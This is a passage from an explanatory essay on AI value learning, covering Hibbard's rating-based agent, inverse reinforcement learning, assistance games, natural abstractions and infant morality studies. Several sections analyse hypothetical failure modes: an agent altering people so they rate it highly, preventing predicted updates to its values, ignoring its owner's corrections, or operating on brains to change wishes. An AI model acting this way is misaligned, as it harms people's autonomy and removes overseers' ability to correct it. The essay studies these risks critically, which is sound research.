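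The second agent has to get values out of a model that may be far too complicated for people to understand, so Hibbard has it question the simulated people inside the model. For each possible future, the agent asks a simulated version of each person to rate their life on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the model is probabilistic, the agent averages the answers each person might give, weighted by probability. In the book, simulated parents or guardians answer for young children.

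Hibbard's initial formula rates each possible future using the judgments of people as they would be in that future. He rejects it because the agent could score highly by altering people until they gave high ratings. He admits in the book that his 2001 proposal had this flaw and might lead machines to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. This comes close to conceding Yudkowsky's 2003 objection, although Hibbard credits other researchers with describing the problem.

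Under the corrected formula, the agent simulates a person as they are now, lets the simulated person explore a simulation of the future, and then asks them to rate it. Hibbard calls the general version a three-argument utility function. Its arguments are the history from which the agent learned its model, the point at which it consults people, and the future they are judging.

Invented ratings for Powell's example show the difference:

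| Future | Rating from the person today | Rating from the person in that future |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary good life | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Permanent stimulation of the satisfaction centres | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An agent that uses the right-hand column chooses the stimulation, while one that uses the middle column chooses the ordinary life. This is a good answer to Powell. It also deals with the molecular speakers, because before the second agent starts to act, the designers list the people whose ratings count. The method needs a rich model of people, which the simple recogniser of 2001 lacked.

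But if the agent keeps using the same people's ratings, those born later never have a say, and people are held to judgements they may now regret. Hibbard thought the agent should periodically update its model, the list of people and their values. He would write the updates into the agent's definition, so his proof that agents keep their utility functions wouldn't apply. But he saw that an agent able to predict an update would have a reason to prevent it, or to influence people so that their new values matched the old ones.

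### Errors and disagreements

The ratings come from simulated people, and the simulation will contain errors. Suppose it wrongly gives a perfect rating to one future in a million. An agent that compares a billion futures will find about a thousand of these, and will prefer them to futures that are merely good. Hibbard also concedes that the simulated people would be looking at a future instead of living in it. Some futures might look pleasant on a short visit and be miserable to live in.

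The agent also has to combine different people's ratings. Hibbard compares the 0-to-1 scale to "one person, one vote". But someone who rates every future either 0 or 1 would have more influence than someone whose ratings all fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

Suppose plan A gives three people ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, while plan B gives each of them 0.6. Plan A has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.60. The philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities should benefit the worst-off, which would favour plan B. Hibbard's 2012 design applies a curve to the ratings before averaging them, so that improvements count for more when a person's rating is low. If the curve is a square root, plan B scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.74. But if the third person's rating under plan A were 0.3, plan A would score higher, by 0.82 to 0.77. A steeper curve could reverse that result, and the theory gives no basis for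 choosing the steepness. In 2019 Hibbard called this part of the design "a hack" and said there seemed to be no good theoretical answers.

### Would it at least prevent extinction?

*Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) discusses how much these problems matter. Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), generally agreed, but said that being able to learn human values doesn't give a machine a reason to act on them. He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn and act on them with making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

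The two-stage design supplies the motivation in theory, since it defines the second agent's goal in terms of people's ratings. Muehlhauser's deeper worry was that nobody knows exactly what "learn human values and maximise their satisfaction" means. He asked, for example, whether uploaded minds would count as human. Hibbard avoids that question at the start by using a list of people, but it would arise again each time the list was updated.

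Hibbard accepted that people's preferences are often inconsistent, and that they change with experience and conflict with one another. Because some groups want to destroy others, he thought designers might have to remove such wishes from the values they gave the machine. But he argued that nearly everyone regards human extinction as close to the worst possible outcome, so any adequate way of combining their values would also rank it near the bottom. Muehlhauser replied that some fates are worse than death, that some philosophers would welcome a painless end to humanity, and that people would hate many futures in which humanity survives. Hibbard said he had no proof of a solution.

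Hibbard nevertheless concludes in his 2012 paper that no unintended action by the second agent will cause human extinction. This doesn't follow, even if every simulated person rates extinction at zero. Suppose everyone rates life as it is at 0.6, and a plan has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of raising all ratings to 0.9. The plan's expected rating is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is higher than 0.6, so the agent chooses the plan. People could prevent this by rating every tolerable future very close to 1, but few would think to do so when asked for a number between 0 and 1.

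Hibbard was more worried that a machine would accurately learn the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominate everyone else on their behalf. His mathematics can't prevent this, because the designers decide whose ratings count.

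## Can values be read off from what people do?

Hibbard's second-stage agent learns people's values by questioning simulated versions of them. Other researchers have tried to infer values from what real people do. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with the behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published some of the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

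### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The observer knows which states the world can be in, what the person can do in each state and where each action tends to lead. The observer also knows the person's policy π, which gives an action π(*s*) for every state *s*, but not the reward R(*s*). For any candidate reward, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

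V(*s*) = R(*s*) + γ × sum over *s′* of P(*s′* | *s*, π(*s*)) × V(*s′*)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Ng and Russell assume that the person behaves optimally. A candidate reward then fits if, in every state, the person's action leads to at least as much value as any other action *a*:

sum over *s′* of P(*s′* | *s*, π(*s*)) × V(*s′*) ≥ sum over *s′* of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*)

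Someone with a two-room flat always walks to the living room and stays there. If the living room gives a reward of *r*₁ per step and the kitchen *r*₂, with a discount factor of γ, then the living room is worth *r*₁ / (1 − γ) and the kitchen is worth *r*₂ + γ*r*₁ / (1 − γ). The difference is *r*₁ − *r*₂, so the behaviour is optimal whenever *r*₁ is at least as large as *r*₂. The person may love the living room, or may hate both rooms and hate the kitchen slightly more. A reward of zero in both rooms also fits. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, zero reward fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

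Ng and Russell choose the reward that makes the person's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe two additions, a cap on the size of the reward and a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. With a cap of 1 in either direction and no penalty, the method gives the living room a reward of 1 and the kitchen −1. This implies that the person dislikes the kitchen as much as they like the living room, although nothing they did suggests that.

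Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why this kind of ambiguity is manageable. Some of it is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change what the person prefers. An observer can remove the rest by watching the person in enough different surroundings, but only if the person always chooses well. For example, when the living room is locked, the person's choice between the kitchen and the hallway shows which of the two they prefer.

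### The guest who takes the cake

People make mistakes, and many of these are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the person's behaviour. The observer sees only π and has to infer both *p* and *R*.

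Suppose a host offers a guest cake or fruit, and the guest takes the cake.

| What the guest wants | How the guest chooses | What the guest takes | What a helpful machine would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Picks the best option | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit, and hates cake | Picks the worst option | Cake | Fruit |
| Neither more than the other | Takes cake out of habit | Cake | Either |

Watching more meals wouldn't help us tell the cake-lover from the cake-hater. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −*p*, as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), because the minus signs cancel, so both people behave identically in every situation.

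Asking the guest doesn't help either, because speaking is also behaviour. A guest who dislikes cake but always picks the worst option would say whatever is most likely to bring more of it, such as "That was delicious." Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if an observer knows what a person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and simply produces the behaviour.

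A machine that acts on such a guess could do great harm. Regret measures this harm as how far the outcome falls short of the best possible one under the person's real reward function. An earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function it can't rule out. If the worst possible regret is 100 points, every policy risks a regret of at least 50.

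### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The cake-hater explanation is far-fetched, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

Anyone who has a planner and a reward can run one on the other and get the behaviour. A pair that fits therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three absurd pairs are barely more complex than the behaviour:

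- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Suppose the shortest program for everything the guest would ever do is a million bits long, and converting between the behaviour and a pair takes at most 100 bits. Then every pair that fits the behaviour is at least 999,900 bits long, and each of the absurd ones is at most 1,000,100. The pair that most people would call correct also has to record which actions were mistakes. If that takes another 50,000 bits, and each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, each absurd pair is far more probable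 than the one most people would call correct.

The second pair is the most worrying in practice because it implies that everything the person does is exactly what they wanted to do. If the person accidentally dropped a plate, a machine using this pair would infer that they wanted to drop it.

The claim that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. One argument for it is that a correct account has to give the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. A "correct"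 pair therefore also contains information about whoever is judging it.

These arguments are plausible but not conclusive, since a compact set of wants and faults might be the shortest description of how people behave. Even then, the correct pair would at best be only slightly shorter than the absurd ones, which are already close to the minimum length. It would also be about as short as its own negative, because "pick the best" and "pick the worst" are about equally short instructions. A programming language might make the second instruction ten bits longer, which would favour the cake-lover by 1,024 to 1, but that preference would come from the language rather than the guest's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in a language built to give the correct pair a very short name.

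### How far the theorem reaches

Armstrong also wrote an informal version, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, and a commenter there tested it with an example from his morning. He had picked up a kitchen knife and could have made a sandwich or stabbed himself, and he made the sandwich. He argued that this one observation ruled out the reward functions under which he wanted to be stabbed, and that many similar examples would rule out most of the other dangerous ones.

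Armstrong agreed that it is easy to rule out any particular reward function. But he said that a great many would remain, and that adding enough examples to single out the right one amounts to writing the reward function by hand. The commenter answered that the theorem shows only that learning needs assumptions, and that there are plenty of natural ones. Armstrong wanted to make the method work, but he thought nobody had stated those assumptions in enough detail to do so.

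The sandwich test relies on knowing in advance that people don't want to be stabbed. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some of them. The theorem therefore shows only that a machine can't learn people's values from behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone.

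How much a designer has to add is less clear. A comment on LessWrong's *reward learning summary* suggests giving more weight to planners that would earn a high reward for a wide range of goals, since evolution would tend to produce them. This makes the cake-hater very unlikely. But it gives the most weight to a perfect planner, and if the guest plans perfectly, they wanted every lapse. The realistic difficulty is distinguishing a guest who wanted the cake from one who is on a diet and gave in.

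Looking inside the person's head could provide more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to please him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. She probably wants the money if her brain estimated her chances from the cards, and to please Bob if it relied on his manner. But to tell which of these her brain did, the observer has to know what the signals in it refer to, much as Soares's diamond-maker had to identify carbon in a new model of physics.

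### Modelling the mistakes

Many methods treat mistakes as random noise. They assume a person chooses action *a* with probability proportional to e^(α × EU(*a*)), where EU(*a*) is the action's expected utility and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 the choices are random, and as α grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. If someone takes cake over fruit 88% of the time and α is 1, cake must be worth about 2 units of utility more to them than fruit.

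Treating people's mistakes as random noise fails if they keep making the same mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats mistakes as noise may predict the smoking very well and infer that the person values it.

Their own model includes false beliefs and a bias called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is *d* steps away counts for only 1 / (1 + *kd*) of its value. With *k* = 1 and one-day steps, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 counts as about $3.44 and the $100 as about $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

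The same thing can happen on a walk to lunch. Suppose a vegetarian café worth 20 points is five steps away, and a donut shop worth 10 is three steps along the same route. The walker divides each value by one plus the number of steps remaining. At the start, the café counts for 20/6 = 3.3 and the donuts for 10/4 = 2.5, so the walker sets off for the café. At the shop door, the donuts count for 10 and the café for only 20/3 = 6.7, so the walker goes in. A "naive" walker doesn't anticipate this change, while a "sophisticated" one takes a longer route to avoid passing the shop.

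The program calculates how probable each of many possible people is given the route, where each person has their own tastes, beliefs, discount rate and noise level. If a naive walker behaves as above, the café must be worth more than 15 points, because otherwise the walker would not have set out for it. It must also be worth less than 30, because otherwise the donuts would not have been tempting enough. The failed trip is therefore evidence that the walker prefers the café.

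Evans and colleagues compared the program with people's judgements in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that a walker knew the area and had gone to the café twice before. When the walker ended up at the donut shop, people rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. When the walker took the long way to the café, they favoured avoiding temptation.
- They gave 71 other people no such background and asked them to write their own explanations. People and program agreed on the three best kinds of explanation for each route, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. For example, the walker might not have known that a noodle shop was closed.
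- They showed 50 people a walker who chose donuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of people thought so too. A version of the program without the bias concluded that the walker preferred donuts.

The third result is weaker than it sounds, because its reported margin of error of seven points either way includes an even split. The experiments also compare the program with other people's guesses, not with what anyone actually wanted. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard. Still, the work shows that an explicit assumption about human error can reverse the conclusion that people value most what they choose most.

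According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that an observer with a wrong model of behaviour will almost always infer an incorrect reward. The paper also cites a later result that, when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. The observer may not notice the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model still yields a well-defined reward, though not necessarily the person's own.

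Some errors are much less harmful. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator whose behaviour fits a reward close to the real one. If the observer is wrong only about how random the demonstrator is, the inferred reward is normally the real one multiplied by a constant. If the observer assumes α = 1 for someone whose α is 2, that person will seem to care twice as much about everything, but their priorities will be in the right order. This error should do little harm when a machine serves one person, but a machine that compares people could mistake a more consistent person for one with stronger wishes.

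Recent work also relaxes the assumptions. Most methods assume that the way a person makes decisions never changes, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) tries to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. *Supervised Reward Inference* uses examples to train a network to learn how behaviour relates to what people want. This removes the need to list people's biases, but the examples must come with the correct rewards. An experimenter can supply these for a game by telling players which goal to pursue, but can't assign people what they want from life.

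### Doing better than people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, poses a version of this question with every practical obstacle removed. In his "easy goal inference problem", a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. It has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem remains wide open.

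Christiano argues that a machine that only has to match an expert can aim to predict the expert's behaviour as accurately as possible. To do better than the expert, it also needs a model of human error to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard. More data improves its predictions but doesn't show which behaviour is a mistake. The model of error therefore determines what the machine will do differently from a person. He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He adds that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone is looking for.

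He accepts that simple models of human error work in narrow areas such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational. He doesn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, Christiano distinguishes two senses in which a machine might learn what someone wants. An ambitious learner works out the person's preferences about the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing them after the person has died. It might act quite differently from the person for years because it expects this to serve their deeper goals. A narrow learner picks up the person's immediate aims, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It corrects only the kinds of mistake that the person would recognise.

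A narrow learner doesn't need a full theory of human error, but this approach seems too limited for a machine that can plan far better than people. Christiano thinks it could achieve more than it appears to. People have some fairly clear aims that help them achieve almost any other, including gaining resources, understanding the world and staying in control of their machines. A machine could pursue these using its full abilities and keep asking questions as circumstances changed. It could also help people carry out sophisticated plans one short step at a time.

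A narrow learner, like Byrnes's machine that asks permission, would need a sound concept of "meaningful control," but it wouldn't need a model of how its owner would want the next thousand years to go.

### Staying uncertain about the goal

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a different arrangement, now often called an assistance game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine act in the same world and share the person's reward function, but only the person knows it. The machine treats the person's actions as evidence about the goal, and the person has a reason to teach it. The machine never has to settle on one answer and pursue it regardless of later evidence.

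Suppose the kitchen robot estimates an 80% chance that the stew on the counter has spoiled. Throwing out spoiled stew earns 10 points, throwing out good stew loses 20, and leaving it alone earns nothing. If the robot throws the stew out without asking, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it first asks an owner who always answers correctly, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. So when the robot is unsure what its owner would want, accepting correction can raise its own expected score.

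If the owner gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, the score from asking falls to 8 − 12*e*. Once *e* is above one third, the robot does better by ignoring the owner. Ignoring the owner is sensible if the robot has judged the owner's reliability correctly but dangerous otherwise, so an assistance game still needs a model of human error. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that to serve an irrational person best, a robot shouldn't always obey them. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such a robot would take control away from the person.

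They also show that uncertainty can give a machine a reason to change people. Suppose leaving someone alone is worth 50 points, but the machine could instead operate on the person's brain to make them want something very easy to provide. The machine assigns a 1% probability to these new wishes counting as the person's real ones. The operation is worth 1,000 points if they count and 45 if they don't. Its expected score is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 45 = 54.55, which is more than 50, so the machine performs the operation. Powell's objection to Hibbard, that a machine would switch on people's satisfaction centres, applies here too unless the machine assigns almost no probability to such wishes being real.

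Assistance games can use speech and corrections as evidence, as well as choices. When a dieter says "please don't offer me cake again", the machine can much more easily tell temptation from preference. It can also check what people say against what they choose. Suppose a person's statements about what they want are right 80% of the time and their choices reveal it 70% of the time. If the machine starts out undecided between two possibilities and both kinds of evidence favour the same one, the odds in favour of that one are 4 × 2.33, or about 9 to 1. This calculation assumes that errors in statements and choices are independent, which they would not be if an advertisement had influenced both. The figures of 80% and 70% are also assumptions about human error, and the machine could not learn them from any amount of watching and listening without further assumptions.

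### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), object to using human preferences as the target for alignment. They argue that preferences don't capture the rich content of human values, and that a single utility function may be unable to represent values that people can't trade off against one another. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A medical assistant, for example, would follow something like the norms of good medical practice instead of maximising its patients' satisfaction.

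Ahmed and colleagues build on this critique. They warn that treating preferences as values can reduce complex, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options. They also worry that people will have fewer ways to contest a system's values as developers replace human raters with language models.

The critique is right that choices leave out a great deal. A guest who refuses cake may be following a religious fast, saving the last slice for a child or simply full, and these reasons call for very different behaviour from a helper. But a machine also has to learn the norms of a role from what people say and do, and doctors break their own norms too. A machine that learns norms therefore still has to tell mistakes from intentions, though professions write down and debate many of their standards.

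Wei Dai's main worry about value learning is what he calls "ignorance of values", rather than their complexity or fragility. He thinks people don't know what their real values are, especially in the unfamiliar situations the future will bring, so designers can't specify them and machines can't learn them. A model of human error wouldn't fix this, because there may be no settled value behind the behaviour. Christiano shares some of this doubt. He thinks there is probably no single fact about what he wants on questions such as how to balance his own welfare against other people's.

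Christiano suggests learning enough about people to help them deliberate with fewer errors, then counting as valuable whatever they would judge valuable after deliberating for long enough. Dai objects to plans like this because people don't already have values about how to deliberate that a machine could learn. Someone would first have to work out which kinds of deliberation lead to good results, which he considers a very hard project in philosophy and social science. A narrow learner can leave that project to people as long as they remain in control.

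## How capable must a system be to learn human moral concepts?

Even a machine that leaves the big decisions to its owner needs some grasp of harm, consent and honesty to recognise when it should ask. Hibbard thought in 2001 that fairly simple machines could learn to recognise happiness, but by 2012 he believed that only powerful AI could learn human values. The capability required depends partly on where moral concepts come from. Any learner that tries to predict the world may learn some of them, but others may require a human brain or upbringing.

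### Would a machine form the same concepts as people?

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different learners in the same world will form roughly the same high-level concepts, and that these are largely the concepts people use every day. His reason is that very little of the information in an object affects things far away from it. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but only its angle affects the rest of the gearbox. A simulation that tracked every atom could predict the gearbox without any concept of an angle. A learner with limited memory can't track every atom, so it has to find the angle. A limited learner therefore has more reason than an unlimited one to use concepts like ours, provided it is capable enough to find them.

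Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one reasoner's concepts must be present in another's. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Bob's variable, like Alice's, has to account for everything that connects X₁ with X₂. Alice can be certain that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when her variable Λ meets two conditions:

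- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is an example. Two well-separated parts of the gas have the same temperature, so it can be measured in either part. Someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing more about how the molecules move in one part by observing those in the other.

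The result holds because Λ can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂, so it is something the two have in common, and Bob's variable must contain everything they have in common. The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, and Alice's variable has to be recoverable even then.

Most real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and finds the median result of each batch, which is the side that came up more often. The two medians will almost always match unless the coin is nearly fair. The same arithmetic applies to people's verdicts on an action. If 60% of people condemn it, two random groups of 1,000 will almost certainly have the same majority verdict, but if 51% do, they will match only about 59% of the time. Widely shared moral judgements are therefore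 much better candidates for natural concepts than contested ones.

The theorem gives little reason to expect that weak systems can learn human moral concepts, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already predict the observations equally well. It also doesn't show that Alice's concept is easy to find in Bob's model. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique, separates the claim that different learners form similar concepts from Wentworth's mathematical account of it. It also criticises the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

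Experiments on neural networks give the hypothesis some support. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even when one handles images and another text. But part of this trend may come from how researchers measure it. According to *The Platonic Brain* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise its similarity scores. *Revisiting* introduced a correction for this effect. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) concludes that networks share structure more than geometry, meaning roughly that they agree better on which things are related than on how far apart they are. Agreement on structure alone wouldn't remove Wentworth's earlier worry about fragility, which was that a machine might measure distances between outcomes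 differently from people.

### What values refer to

Suppose a friend went missing ten years ago and you hope she is living happily somewhere. You want her to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that she is. Yet you may never find out, and your idea of her life is part of your model of the world. Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People's values depend on latent variables, which are parts of a world model that are inferred rather than observed directly, and a machine has to work out what, if anything, these variables refer to in the real world.

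Wentworth models a person as choosing actions to maximise E[*u*(X)], the expected value of a utility function *u* over all the variables X in the person's world model, most of which are latent. If a machine asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds, their rankings reflect only their estimates of *u*. In Wentworth's example, some of these worlds contain a genocide in an obscure country. People rank such a world low if they notice mass graves in the pictures, but otherwise they may rank it as highly as a peaceful one. The machine may then learn to keep genocides out of the news rather than prevent them. Hibbard's second-stage agent has a similar weakness, because simulated people can rate only what they notice while exploring a future.

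The machine therefore needs to optimise *u* itself, but some of the variables in *u* may not refer to anything. A person might care about the happiness of ghosts. A machine that adopts this person's world model will make bad predictions, and one that uses a better model will have nothing in it that corresponds to ghosts. Abram Demski, whose earlier writing gave the problem its name, suggested that the machine should learn how people would want it to handle such cases. People already have some practice with them. For example, someone who stops believing in ghosts may still want to look after the graves.

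Watching people's choices more closely wouldn't teach a machine all their values. You may care about the happiness of strangers your actions will never affect, and your choices then contain no evidence of it. To learn this value, a machine needs another source of information and a model of what people believe exists, both of which a smile recogniser lacks.

### Trees and values

In August 2020 Wentworth was fairly hopeful that ordinary machine learning would produce the right concepts. He argued in *Alignment By Default* that a perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about trees, but nobody could easily point to the trees in it. Trees are easier to find in neural networks that learn to predict images, because a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, often responds to them. He thought "human" was a natural concept too, and that people have values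 much as trees have branching patterns. Evolution produced both the values and the branching patterns through a messy series of accidents, but "tree" is still a useful concept.

He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would contain a simple representation of human values. In a later comment, he said this figure was about the things people care about, such as trees and other people, and raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain that "human values" is itself a natural concept. Even in 2020, he gave only about a 10% chance that the whole process would lead to an AI that acts on those values.

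Wentworth had been more pessimistic in an earlier exchange with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Shah pointed out that simple handwritten rules for vision or speech would also be fragile, and that machine learning handles both well. He blamed the strange mistakes of image classifiers on their data. He thought a system that had more varied images, sound and touch, and could act and see the results, should learn to understand objects as people do. It might lack the concept of a Christmas tree, but its concept of a tree would be approximately ours. Shah didn't claim that this kind of data would teach a machine what people value, and said he didn't know what data would. But he saw no reason why systems that could predict motion or write captions shouldn't become very good at predicting human values.

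Wentworth accepted the prediction about trees but gave three reasons why it might not extend to values:

- Values concern situations that never happen, as well as those that do.
- A tree is a recurring pattern of matter that helps with prediction, whereas a sufficiently detailed model could predict the world without attributing goals to anyone.
- People mostly agree about what counts as a tree, but they disagree about values, and even about what values are.

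The second reason is the weakest for realistic machines. Someone with unlimited computing power might predict a chess game from the players' atoms, but everyone else has to assume that the players want to win. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, the introduction to Wentworth's research project, added that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it, and Wentworth agreed. If people write laws and quarrel over justice, a machine needs the concept to predict them, even if it would have no use for the concept on a planet without people.

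The third reason is harder to answer. Commenters on the same post described how much even practical concepts can differ. Traditional Polynesian navigators follow a voyage by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some anthropologists assumed the island was an emergency port, although it may not exist. Wentworth replied that different people may use different natural concepts, but that these concepts have clear gaps between them, so a few examples are enough to show which one somebody means. This might work for "snow" between two people who have both seen it, but it is much less clear that two people's concepts of fairness have such gaps between them.

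Wentworth also thought a match between human and machine concepts would be useless for safety if nobody could verify it. He compared relying on an unverified match to building the world's largest bridge without running any simulations, because smaller ones had stayed up. Another participant replied that what matters is whether the bridge stands, and Shah said he was only predicting what machines would learn. Tests of moral judgement can support Shah's prediction, but they don't provide the assurance Wentworth wanted.

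### What infants start with

All humans learn moral concepts, but it is unclear how much evolution gives them to start with. In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported an experiment in which infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the researchers offered the infants both characters, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. According to *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), the three psychologists concluded that the ability to judge individuals by how they treat others is innate.

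That paper proposed a simpler explanation. The climber bounced after it reached the top, and the infants may just have liked the character that went with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared this explanation with a social one and concluded that the infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. But other laboratories had trouble repeating the original result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

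The largest replication of the hill experiment found no evidence that infants prefer the helper. Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 of them in the analysis. Of those who saw a helper and a hinderer, 49.34% preferred the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an object with no goals, about 56% preferred the one that pushed it up, which was also consistent with chance. If about half the infants were in each condition, the margin of error for each is roughly six percentage points, so the study would easily have detected a preference as strong as the one reported in 2007.

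This doesn't rule out an early moral sense. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a preference for helpers in a different scenario, in which characters helped or hindered with a ball. The study measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for, which may be more sensitive. But infants had trouble with characters who sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. Even a reliable preference at six months wouldn't prove that the preference was innate, because by then infants have spent half a year around people helping and failing to help. An innate tendency might also appear only later, as teeth do.

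The infant studies therefore give us less reason than we had in 2007 to think that a machine needs a built-in preference for helpers. But they don't show that experience alone is enough, because all the infants had human brains, with whatever rewards and tendencies evolution put there.

### Learning from pictures and from writing

Children can often learn a new word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell infer that children must do most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. A small neural network can do some of this work too. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained one on 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match video frames with words that people spoke at the time. Given a word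 such as "ball", it picked the matching picture out of four 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained on 400 million captioned images scored 66.7% on the same test.

Sixty-one hours was only about 1% of the child's waking life in that period, so simple object concepts seem to need surprisingly little data and no specialised machinery. But the test covered words such as "ball", "car" and "crib". Whether something is "stolen" depends on ownership and permission, and a video of a child taking another child's toy can look the same whether or not the owner agreed to lend it. A learner therefore needs to know much more before it can connect "stolen" to what it sees.

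Writing is a richer source because people often state what a camera misses. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. Its penalty for each word is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. In the sentence "She read her sister's diary, and when her sister found out she was furious", a model that has learned only which words commonly describe feelings might give "furious" a probability of 1/16, for a penalty of 4 bits. A model that has also learned something about privacy and betrayal might give it 1/2, for a penalty of 1 bit. Training reduces the penalty, so it strengthens whatever helps the model distinguish betrayal from an innocent surprise.

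Another comment on Wentworth's project argued similarly that a system can't predict English captions well without describing the pictures in terms of English concepts. Predicting captions partly avoids the pointers problem, because words already name the latent variables people care about. Writing also covers much of what Wentworth thought would be missing. Novels, laws and arguments deal with situations that never happened, and people write about the welfare of strangers they can't affect.

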